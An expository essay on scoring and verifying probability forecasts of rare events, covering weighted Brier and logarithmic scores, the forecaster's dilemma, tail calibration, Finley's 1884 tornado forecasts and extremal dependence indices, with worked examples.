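A forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent misleads people considering precautions that would prevent losses of 100 to 1,000 times their cost. The city with the flood barrier, whose threshold was 0.2 percent, is one of them. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so these people count as 0.9 percent of all users. A forecaster who says 51 percent instead of 50 misleads 1 percent of users, so the score penalizes the two errors about equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the logarithmic score spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold. On that scale, the first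 group covers 2.31 units and the second 0.04.

Neither weighting describes any real population of users. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50 percent, where the precaution costs more than half of what it could save. Insurers and civil defence agencies rarely face such a choice.

### Choosing the weight

A checker who knows roughly what decisions are at stake can pick a weight to match. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes this for medical risk models. A convenient set of weights, described in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), is

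w(c) ∝ c^(α − 1)(1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both fall to 0 gives the logarithmic score. Lowering α alone puts more weight on small thresholds.

For example, α = ½ and β = 1 give the weight 1/√c. The penalty is then (2/3)q^(3/2) if the event does not happen, and 4/3 − 2√q + (2/3)q^(3/2) if it does. Under this score, forecasting 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent adds about 7 times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 51 percent for a fair coin. Forecasting 0.1 percent when the truth is 1 percent adds about 10 times as much. The largest possible penalty is 4/3, so no single event can ruin a forecaster's score. This score is strictly proper, and someone who mainly cares about risks around 1 percent might reasonably prefer it to either of the usual two.

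The checker can also ignore irrelevant thresholds. Flores and colleagues do this by averaging the users' losses over a chosen range of thresholds, which requires changing the Brier or logarithmic formula only slightly. They move any forecast outside the range to the nearest end before scoring it, then subtract a correction that does not depend on the forecast. They tested this on four models that predict breast cancer. American guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, but they disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66 percent, 3 percent or something in between. One of the four models was trained with a threshold of 2 percent in mind. It had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But over the range from 1.66 to 3 percent, its average loss was about 18 percent lower than theirs.

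However, a score restricted in this way is proper but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believes a woman's risk is 0.1 percent gets the same score by reporting 1.5 percent, because nobody with a threshold in the range would act on either number. The restricted score is a good guide for prescribing tamoxifen, but it can't show whether a model distinguishes a risk of one in 100 from one in 1,000.

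### Brier or logarithmic?

Statisticians have argued for decades about which of the two standard scores is better. The meteorological statistician Stephen Jewson thinks the Brier score is too lenient towards forecasts of zero. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 10, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 4. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) calls the forecast of zero a disaster because any occurrence of the event proves it wrong, whereas 1 in 4 is only inexact. Similarly, if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, zero scores better than 1 in 400. Serafini and colleagues show that, in general, zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

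Jewson acknowledges that his argument appeals to intuition, and the threshold view explains why intuition differs from the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, a forecast of zero misleads only people whose precautions cost less than a thousandth of the loss, and each of them loses at most 0.1 percent of that loss on average. A forecast of 0.25 percent misleads a wider range of people, some of whom lose more. If thresholds were spread evenly, the forecast of zero would do less harm. But thresholds for disasters probably aren't spread evenly, because many precautions are extremely cheap compared with what they prevent.

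The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. A strong argument for it is that it measures evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1 percent, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it happens. The first forecaster's logarithmic score is better by ln 10, or 2.3. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the first by 10 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is also 2.3. Over many forecasts, the difference in total scores still equals the logarithm of the odds, provided that each forecast takes account of earlier outcomes. This difference is also the logarithm of the winnings from the betting test described earlier, if the checker bets according to one forecaster's probabilities at the other's odds. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that no other proper score has this connection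 with evidence.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, gives another argument for the logarithmic score. He requires a score to be additive and strictly proper, and to depend only on the probability given to what actually happened. He shows that only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements. The Brier score fails the last one when there are three or more outcomes. In an example from MacKay, two people each give Brazil a 50 percent chance of beating Ghana. The first gives the remaining 50 percent to a draw, while the second gives 30 percent to a draw and 20 percent to a loss. When Brazil wins, both get the same logarithmic score, but the second gets a better Brier score.

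This requirement doesn't single out the logarithmic score for yes-or-no events. The probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score also depends only on the probability given to what happened. Bickel notes that the uniqueness proof needs more than two outcomes, and that with two outcomes all the standard rules rank any set of forecasts of a single event in the same order. Since most forecasts of rare events are yes-or-no, the argument from evidence is the better reason to use logarithms.

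In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), the economist Reinhard Selten makes the best-known objection to the logarithmic score, which is that it is hypersensitive to tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Someone who states zero for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance gets the worst possible expected score, even though hardly any decision could depend on the difference. Selten also wants the score to be symmetrical, so that stating 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent is penalized as much as the reverse. He thinks that when two theories disagree and we don't know which is right, the score should not favour either in advance. Only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it are symmetrical in this way.

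Selten's demand for symmetry is less convincing than his worry about sensitivity. The two errors mislead the same users but harm them unequally. If the forecast is 0.1 percent and the truth is 1 percent, the people who suffer most are those with thresholds near 0.1 percent, who skip cheap protection against a considerable risk. If the forecast is 1 percent and the truth is 0.1 percent, those who suffer most have thresholds near 1 percent and buy protection that the risk doesn't justify. A symmetrical score treats these groups as equally important, but a checker may have good reason not to.

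His worry about sensitivity is serious in practice because a single case can dominate a record. When an event forecast at one in a million happens, the penalty is 13.8, about the same as the total for 20 coin tosses forecast at 50 percent. The penalty is the same if the event did not happen but someone recorded that it did. The news questions checked by hand showed that such mistakes can be far more common than one in a million.

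In practice, the choice of scoring rule often makes little difference. Over five years, 1,030 students at Stanford University took exams in which they assigned probabilities to four possible answers to each question. Bickel found that ranking the students by total logarithmic score or by total Brier-type score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.991. But exam answers are rarely one-in-a-thousand events, so this result doesn't show that the two scores would agree as well for very small probabilities.

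### Forecasts of zero, and caps

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studies forecasts from the public website Good Judgment Open, reports that answers of 0 and 100 percent are "not uncommon". Logarithmic scoring would have required replacing each zero with a small number, and the researchers could not justify one choice over another, so they used the Brier score. If an event given zero happens, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 when the zero is replaced with 1 percent, 9.2 with 0.01 percent, and 13.8 with one in a million. With one such event in 100 questions, the forecaster's average score would differ by 0.09 depending on whether the replacement was 1 percent or one in a million.

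Metaculus, whose scores are all based on logarithms, avoids the problem by requiring answers to yes-or-no questions to lie between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, according to its *Scores FAQ*. It rescales the logarithmic score so that a perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of 50 percent gets 0, which makes the worst possible result −897. The FAQ also warns users about extreme answers. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 on the unscaled score if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. This change breaks even at odds of about 250 to 1, so it improves the expected score only for someone who is at least 99.6 percent sure.

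A floor of 0.1 percent removes the thresholds below it, which belong to users whose precautions would prevent losses more than 1,000 times their cost. The floor hardly affects anyone's score, since a forecaster who correctly believes one in a million and has to say 0.1 percent loses only 0.001 per question. But it hides information needed to check very small probabilities, because someone who believes 0.1 percent and someone who believes one in a million give the same answer. If many forecasts at the floor come from people who would have answered lower, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the events will happen, and the forecasters will look as if they overestimate small risks. A checker should read an answer at the floor as "0.1 percent or less".

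### Should forecasters report the high end of their range?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring rules inflate estimates of small risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero can suffer an infinite penalty if the event happens, while one who overestimates the probability loses little. They conclude that a forecaster who has only a range of estimates should rationally report the higher end.

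Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event's true probability is 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent, and finds the three equally likely. For any stated q, the expected penalty is

p × (penalty if it happens) + (1 − p) × (penalty if it does not).

The expected score is linear in p, so averaging it over the three possible values of p gives the same result as using their mean. The best forecast is therefore the mean, 0.37 percent, under every proper score, however lopsided its penalties. Under the logarithmic score, which Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, reporting the high end of the range, 1 percent, instead of the mean adds 0.0026 to the expected penalty, more than the 0.0021 added by reporting the median, 0.1 percent.

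Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that proper scores reward the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. The two can differ widely. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 0.1 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.01 to 1 percent, the mean is about 0.27 percent, which is higher than roughly three-quarters of the values the forecaster considers possible. If the range extended a factor of 30 in each direction instead of 10, the mean would be about 8.5 times the median.

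But reporting the mean does not inflate the risk. Suppose the forecaster with three possible values faces 3,000 such events, and each probability turns out to be right for 1,000 of them. On average, 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1 events will happen, which is 0.37 percent of 3,000. A forecaster who reported the median would expect only 3. The mean is also the right number to compare with C/L when deciding on a precaution. The median describes the middle of a forecaster's uncertainty, but publishing it as the probability of the event usually understates the risk when the range spans several powers of ten.

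Scoring can push small probabilities up when forecasters dislike risk. The argument for the mean assumes that forecasters want the best average score, but some may care more about avoiding a terrible one. Bickel analyses forecasters whose dislike of risk follows a standard exponential form. Under the logarithmic score, such a forecaster does best by dividing the log odds of their real belief by 1 + k, where k measures the dislike of risk, and reporting the resulting probability. Someone with k = 0.1 would give up about 0.05 points to avoid a coin toss for one point, and would say 0.19 percent when believing 0.1 percent. Bickel finds that these distortions are usually minor, and that in many situations the logarithmic score is least affected. Forecasters who enjoy risk, perhaps because only the top few win prizes, shift their answers towards 0 and 100 percent.

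### What a different score can add

None of these rules creates more events. Suppose two forecasters each give a constant probability to the same n cases, q₁ and a smaller q₂, and k events happen. The first has the better Brier score if

k/n > (q₁ + q₂)/2,

and the better logarithmic score if

k/n > A/(A + ln(q₁/q₂)), where A = ln((1 − q₂)/(1 − q₁)).

When two forecasters each give the same probability for every case, the outcomes affect which one scores better only through the number of events. With forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the forecaster who said 1 percent scores better if the observed event rate is above 0.55 percent under the Brier score, or above 0.39 percent under the logarithmic score. In 1,000 cases, that means 6 or more events under the Brier score and 4 or more under the logarithmic score. The two scores rank the forecasters differently only if there are exactly 4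 or 5 events, which has a chance of about 6 percent if the true probability is 1 percent, and 2 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

In the 10,000-cell comparison by Serafini and colleagues, the logarithmic score needed one fewer cell with an earthquake than the Brier score to favour the higher forecast. This lower cut-off reduced the chance of an undecided result from 79 to 70 percent when the higher forecast was right, but it also made it slightly easier to favour that forecast by mistake.

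The choice of score can matter more when forecasts vary from case to case, because the score then also depends on which events happened. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1 percent to all of 1,000 cases, while another gives 1 percent to 100 of them and one in a million to the other 900. Two events happen, one in each group. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, by 0.007 in total, because they gave 1 percent to one of the events. The first has the better logarithmic score, by 4.6, because the second gave the other event only a one-in-a-million chance. That difference corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster's probabilities, and it depends almost entirely on that one event.

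## Why does judging forecasters by the disasters alone mislead?

A single event can decide which of two forecasters scores better over a thousand cases. Outside the technical literature, people often judge forecasters by that event alone. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, Italian authorities put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court found all seven guilty of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it.

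When people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time, and a skilful forecaster who gives honest small probabilities is bound to look bad (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, *Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2017).

### Choosing cases by outcome or by forecast

Suppose a river has a 10 percent chance of flooding on a wet day and a 0.1 percent chance on a dry day. Over 100 wet days and 1,000 dry days, it floods 11 times, 10 of them on wet days. An accurate forecaster gives those same probabilities, while an alarmist gives 50 percent on wet days and 5 percent on dry days. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

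| Days scored | Accurate forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 days with floods | 0.827 | 0.309 |
| The 100 wet days | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| All 1,100 days | 0.009 | 0.026 |

The alarmist wins easily on the flood days but loses on both other sets. Scoring only the wet days is a fair way to focus on dangerous conditions, because both forecasters knew which days were wet before they gave their forecasts. A checker could also select the days on which the alarmist said 50 percent, which are the same 100 wet days. The river flooded on 10 of them, so the alarmist overstated the risk fivefold.

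The floods are evidence for the alarmist. On the logarithmic score, the alarmist gains 20 points on the accurate forecaster over the 11 floods but loses 103 points over the 1,089 days without a flood. Someone who looks only at the floods misses this larger loss.

Counting disasters more heavily, without dropping the other days, causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a checker multiplies the penalty by W whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then gets the best expected score by reporting

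q = Wp / (Wp + 1 − p).

If disasters count 10 times as much as other outcomes (W = 10), a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 1 percent should report 9.2 percent. As W grows, the best report approaches 100 percent, which is also the best report when the checker scores only disasters. Weighting any proper score by outcome in this way makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof by Gneiting and Ranjan for forecasts of measured quantities.

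Choosing cases by information that the forecaster had does not create this incentive. If the checker scores only wet days, a forecaster who knew it was wet and believes the chance is 10 percent still does best by saying 10 percent. But if the checker picks days using a river gauge that the forecaster could not see, an honest forecast could look too low on those days.

### A forecaster who is always too high

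Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated values, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster, whom they call perfect, knew the predictable part. Another knew only the long-run distribution and always forecast its average, zero. The third, the extremist, knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

Over all cases, the perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 on average, the long-run forecaster by 0.80 and the extremist by 2.51. For values above 1.64, roughly the top 5 percent, the averages were 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16 respectively, so the extremist had the smallest average miss.

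The extremist wins there because very high values are partly due to luck. When the value is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster is typically 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster won even among the extreme values. The dilemma is therefore worst where little is predictable, and they suggest the economy and earthquakes as examples.

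In 2010, Denrell and Fang found that economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. They concluded that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event is a sign of poor judgement. That fits forecasters who habitually make bold predictions, but it would be unfair to someone who rarely predicts disaster and was right to do so this time. We can tell the two apart only by looking at the rest of their forecasts.

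### Weighting the scale instead of the outcomes

Someone who cares mainly about floods may still want a score that concentrates on them. For a measured quantity, such as rainfall, this is possible without losing propriety if forecasters state a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

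where y is the outcome and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each level z, the bracket is the error in answering the yes-or-no question "will the outcome be at most z?", and its square is a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these scores over all levels. Lower is better, and for a forecaster who states a single number with certainty it is just the distance between forecast and outcome.

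The threshold-weighted version, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, gives some levels more weight than others:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz.

Setting w(z) to 1 above 50 millimetres of rain and to 0 below keeps only the questions about heavy rain. The checker asks these questions every day, including days when it hardly rains, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of heavy rain gets a worse score on each of those days. The score remains proper because it is a sum of proper scores whose weights do not depend on the outcome.

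Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two logarithmic scores for the same purpose, also in 2011. Let f be the density of the forecast distribution and P = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz. With w equal to 1 above a threshold and 0 below, P is the stated probability of exceeding the threshold. The scores are

conditional likelihood: −w(y) ln(f(y)/P)
censored likelihood: −w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − P).

When the outcome exceeds the threshold, the conditional score measures how well the forecaster predicted its size, given that it would do so. Otherwise, the conditional score is zero. The censored score also assesses the forecast probability P of exceeding the threshold, because it gives a penalty of −ln(1 − P) each time the outcome stays below.

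For example, suppose two forecasters predict daily rainfall for 100 days. One gives a 1 percent chance of more than 50 millimetres every day, and the other gives 10 percent. They agree that if rain does exceed 50 millimetres, the excess will follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 millimetres. For a forecaster who states probability a, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 5a² on a day below the threshold. On a day with 50 + x millimetres it is

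x − 20a(1 − e^(−x/10)) + 5a².

On one of the 100 days, 70 millimetres of rain falls, so x = 20. On the other 99 days, the total stays below 50 millimetres.

| Score | Forecaster | 99 other days | The 70 mm day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1% | 0.05 | 19.83 | 19.88 |
| | 10% | 4.95 | 18.32 | 23.27 |
| Censored likelihood | 1% | 0.99 | 8.91 | 9.90 |
| | 10% | 10.43 | 6.61 | 17.04 |
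| Conditional likelihood | 1% | 0 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| | 10% | 0 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

On the first two measures, the 10 percent forecaster scores better on the day of the heavy rain, but the 1 percent forecaster scores better over all 100 days. The conditional score cannot distinguish between them because they disagree only about how often heavy rain occurs, so it is a poor choice for checking small probabilities.

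In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist scored better than the perfect forecaster, 0.79 to 0.96, when the ordinary CRPS was restricted to values above 1.64. The weighted scores ranked the forecasters correctly. With the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

### US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues then compared four statistical models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation from early 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest predicted each series from its own recent values and held the typical size of economic shocks constant. A more flexible version let both the relationship to recent values and the size of shocks change over time. The other two models forecast growth and inflation jointly with unemployment and interest rates, and over all quarters they did no better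 than the flexible model. A quarter counted as "extreme" for growth if growth was below 0.1 percent, and for inflation if inflation was above 0.98 percent. Each group contained about a tenth of all quarters. The table shows average scores for forecasts of the current quarter.

| Forecasts scored | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, all quarters (CRPS) | 0.330 | 0.292 |
| Growth, extreme quarters only (CRPS) | 0.654 | 0.659 |
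| Growth, all quarters (threshold-weighted) | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Inflation, all quarters (CRPS) | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Inflation, extreme quarters only (CRPS) | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Inflation, all quarters (threshold-weighted) | 0.026 | 0.018 |

The flexible model does better over the whole record and on the threshold-weighted score, but worse when only the extreme quarters are scored. For growth in those quarters, the flexible and simple models are almost tied on the CRPS, but the simple model does clearly better on the logarithmic score, by 1.63 to 2.02. Scoring only the extreme quarters also produced an absurd result for inflation, as all four models seemed to predict it better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

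These results cover one country over 106 quarters, with only about ten extreme quarters for each series. The differences between models were also generally less statistically significant with the threshold-weighted score than with the ordinary CRPS.

### Weighted scores still need events

A weighted score removes the incentive to exaggerate but adds no information. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests of whether one forecaster's average score was really better than another's. The true distribution was a bell curve, and the wrong forecast had heavier tails. They chose the sample size so that, on average, five observations would fall beyond the threshold. When the threshold was far out in the tail, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests using any weighted score.

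The Neyman-Pearson lemma largely explains why judging forecasters by the disasters alone misleads. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them uses the difference between their total logarithmic scores over all the data, so dropping the ordinary observations can only weaken the test.

In practice neither forecast is exactly right, so Lerch and colleagues also tried cases where both were wrong and differed only in the upper half of the distribution. When the true tail was heavy, the weighted scores increasingly favored the forecast with the lighter tail as the threshold rose. With 100 observations and a high threshold, often no observation exceeded it. In the rainfall example, the penalty on a day without heavy rain is 5a², so until heavy rain comes, a forecaster who gives it no chance scores best.

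Users of the forecasts also need to fix the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose the winner by choosing the threshold. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulated one forecaster who issued the long-run distribution every day and another who knew each day's conditions but overstated the expected amount by half. The second forecaster scored better at most thresholds, but the first scored better at those above about the 96th percentile.

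### No average score can pin down the tail

The harder problem would remain even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the truth. Call the true distribution G and take another distribution H with a heavier tail. Now mix them, giving H a small weight λ:

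M = (1 − λ)G + λH.

Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecasting A when B is true. Brehmer and Strokorb show that forecasting M instead of G raises the expected penalty by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, H) − S(H, H)).

This approaches zero as λ does. But however small λ is, almost all of M's probability sufficiently far out comes from H, so M has the heavier tail.

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1 million. A forecaster gives 99.9 percent weight to this distribution and 0.1 percent to a fat-tailed one in which the chance of exceeding z million is (1 + z)^(−1.5). The expected CRPS is 0.5 for the true distribution and 0.50000003 for the mixture. Yet the true chance of a loss above $20 million is about one in 490 million, while the mixture puts it at about one in 96,000. If the mixture were true and the forecaster used the exponential distribution alone,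 the difference in expected CRPS would be equally small, but an insurer relying on that forecast would underestimate the chance of such a loss by a factor of about 5,000.

Taillardat and colleagues had shown this for the threshold-weighted CRPS, and also found that very different errors can get the same score. In one of their examples, the level exceeded once in 1,000 cases is about 10. By their formula, a forecaster who puts that level at about 4 and one who puts it at about 21 both have an expected CRPS of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a correct forecast. The scores show that both forecasters are wrong, but not that one understates the danger and the other exaggerates it.

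These results concern the shape of the tail as it extends without limit, and they do not rule out checking a particular small probability. By the rule of three, about 288,000 independent cases without a loss above $20 million would be enough to reject the mixture's probability of one in 96,000. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want a high quantile, or the average loss above it, and that scores can assess these better. For most real hazards, the shortage of cases is a bigger problem than the theorem.

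### Checking the tail directly

An average score can hide poor forecasts in the tail, so a checker can examine the tail separately. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show that the theorem still applies when several scoring rules are used together, and they propose a check of calibration for extreme outcomes.

The usual way to check the calibration of forecasts of a measured quantity is to find the percentile of each outcome in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. But a forecaster who is sometimes too high and sometimes too low can pass this check and still be wrong about extremes, because the errors cancel.

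Tail calibration adds two conditions above a high threshold t. The first, on frequency, is ordinary calibration for exceeding t. The number of exceedances divided by the sum of their forecast probabilities over all forecasts should be close to 1. If more than 50 millimetres of rain falls on 10 of 1,000 days, a forecaster who said 1 percent each day has a ratio of 10/10 = 1, and one who said 10 percent has a ratio of 10/100 = 0.1. A ratio above 1 means the probabilities were too low.

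The other condition concerns severity. For each outcome y above the threshold, the checker calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the percentile of y among the values above t that the forecaster thought possible. For the 70-millimetre day this is 1 − e^(−2), or the 86th percentile, for both forecasters. Over many exceedances these percentiles should also spread evenly. If too many are near 100, the forecast tail is too light.

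The severity check uses only cases where the outcome exceeded a high threshold, as in the forecaster's dilemma, but it compares those outcomes with what the forecaster said would happen if the threshold were exceeded. An alarmist can pass because the check ignores the stated probability of exceeding the threshold, so Allen and colleagues insist on checking frequency as well. They combine the two checks by counting the exceedances whose percentile is at most u and dividing by the sum of those stated probabilities over all forecasts. For calibrated forecasts, a plot of this ratio against u follows the diagonal. They define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises, but in practice the checker tries a few high thresholds.

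They tested the method on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Each original forecast was a set of 51 computer simulations, which gave no chance to more rain than the wettest simulation produced. Two statistical corrections made these forecasts much more reliable overall. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1 percent better, so an ordinary comparison would have slightly favoured it. But its tail was much too light, while the plots for the generalised extreme value version stayed close to the diagonal.

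The extreme value version did less well on formal tests. It failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres and narrowly failed the frequency test at 15 millimetres, but the other methods failed both tests far more decisively at the two higher thresholds. The tests overstated the evidence against each method because they treated neighbouring stations as independent, even though these often get rain from the same storm.

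Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration does not require resolution, so a forecaster who issues the correct long-run distribution every day passes. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the check within groups of cases that share information known beforehand, such as wet days and dry days in the river example.

### Training models to get the tail right

Weather services usually fit their statistical models by minimising an average score such as the CRPS. Such a score barely reflects errors in the tail, so the models can be poorly calibrated there. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied this problem in three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They treated winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5 percent, as extreme.

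In one experiment, 100 neural networks of the same design differed only in the randomness of training. All had almost the same continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and good overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. If a weather service had chosen among them by CRPS, the quality of its storm forecasts would have depended largely on chance.

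Wessel and colleagues then added a second term to the quantity that the models minimise. This term was either the average distance from the diagonal in a tail calibration plot or the threshold-weighted CRPS. They tried both versions on a simple regression model, the neural networks and a set of generative networks, which produce samples of possible wind speeds. The table shows how the averages changed on later data, where negative numbers are improvements.

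| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | Tail calibration | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural networks | Tail calibration | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative networks | Tail calibration | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

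The 187 percent is misleadingly large because the simple model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. But penalising tail miscalibration directly made ordinary forecasts less reliable for all three models, and it barely helped the neural networks on average. Adding the weighted CRPS removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in every case and did little harm elsewhere, so it is the better choice on this evidence.

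Both methods need enough extreme observations to learn from. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger, more damaging winds but had too few observations of them.

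## How do weather services verify forecasts of rare severe events?

Weather services have had too few extreme cases to work with since the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996) pools Finley's results into one table in *The Finley Affair*.

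| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times, or 96.6 percent of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

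Percent correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Under the rule of acting when p > C/L, this equal weighting suits only people whose precaution costs half the loss it could prevent. Tornadoes followed 28 percent of Finley's "yes" forecasts and 0.85 percent of his "no" forecasts, so the two amounted to probability forecasts of those values. Anyone whose precaution cost between 0.85 and 28 percent of the loss it could prevent would have done better by following Finley's forecasts than by always or never taking the precaution.

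Gilbert and others proposed better measures within months. Two basic quantities are the hit rate H, the share of events that the forecaster predicted, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event:

H = hits/(hits + misses) = 28/51 ≈ 0.55
F = false alarms/(false alarms + correct negatives) = 72/2,752 ≈ 0.026.

F is small here even though 72 percent of Finley's tornado forecasts were false alarms, because it divides by all the quiet days. Gilbert's own measure, now called the threat score or critical success index, leaves out the correct negatives:

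threat score = hits/(hits + misses + false alarms) = 28/123 ≈ 0.23.

He also proposed a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would have had 100 × 51/2,803 ≈ 1.8 hits, and subtracting these from the numerator and denominator lowers Finley's score to 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested H − F, which is 0.52. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on all three measures.

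### Scores that fade as events get rarer

These measures can compare two forecasters over the same days, but it is harder to use them to judge how well a service forecasts violent weather compared with ordinary weather. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland by the Met Office, the British weather service. As they raised the rainfall threshold for an event, the hit rate, Peirce's score and the chance-corrected threat score fell towards zero, while percent correct rose towards 100.

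Suppose an event has base rate p and a forecaster predicts it exactly as often as it happens. Random forecasts would catch a fraction p of the events (the hit rate), so hits would make up p² of all cases. For real weather forecasts, the proportion of hits among all cases typically shrinks more slowly as events become rarer, roughly as p^(1/η), where η is a constant between ½ and 1. The hit rate then falls roughly as p^(1/η − 1), which is slower than for random forecasts but still approaches zero. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate levels off above zero as events become rarer.

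Their extreme dependency score, or EDS, measures how fast the hits disappear:

EDS = 2 ln p / ln(Hp) − 1.

The EDS is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. At Eskdalemuir, it settled near two-thirds for the heaviest rain. A forecaster whose hit rate is p^0.2, where p is the base rate, has an EDS of exactly two-thirds at every base rate. The table shows that forecaster's scores on other measures. The table's last two columns are newer indices, defined below.

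| Base rate | Hit rate | Percent correct | Threat score | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 92.6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 40% | 98.8 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 99.85 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, this forecaster catches a quarter of the events, about 250 times as many as someone who issues the same number of forecasts at random would catch. Yet this forecaster is right 99.85 percent of the time, barely more often than the random forecaster, who would be right 99.80 percent of the time.

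### The extremal dependence indices

The EDS ignores false alarms, so anyone can get a perfect score by forecasting the event every day. It also changes with the base rate when H and F stay the same. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, therefore proposed two replacements, the extremal dependence index and its symmetric form:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)) / (ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)).

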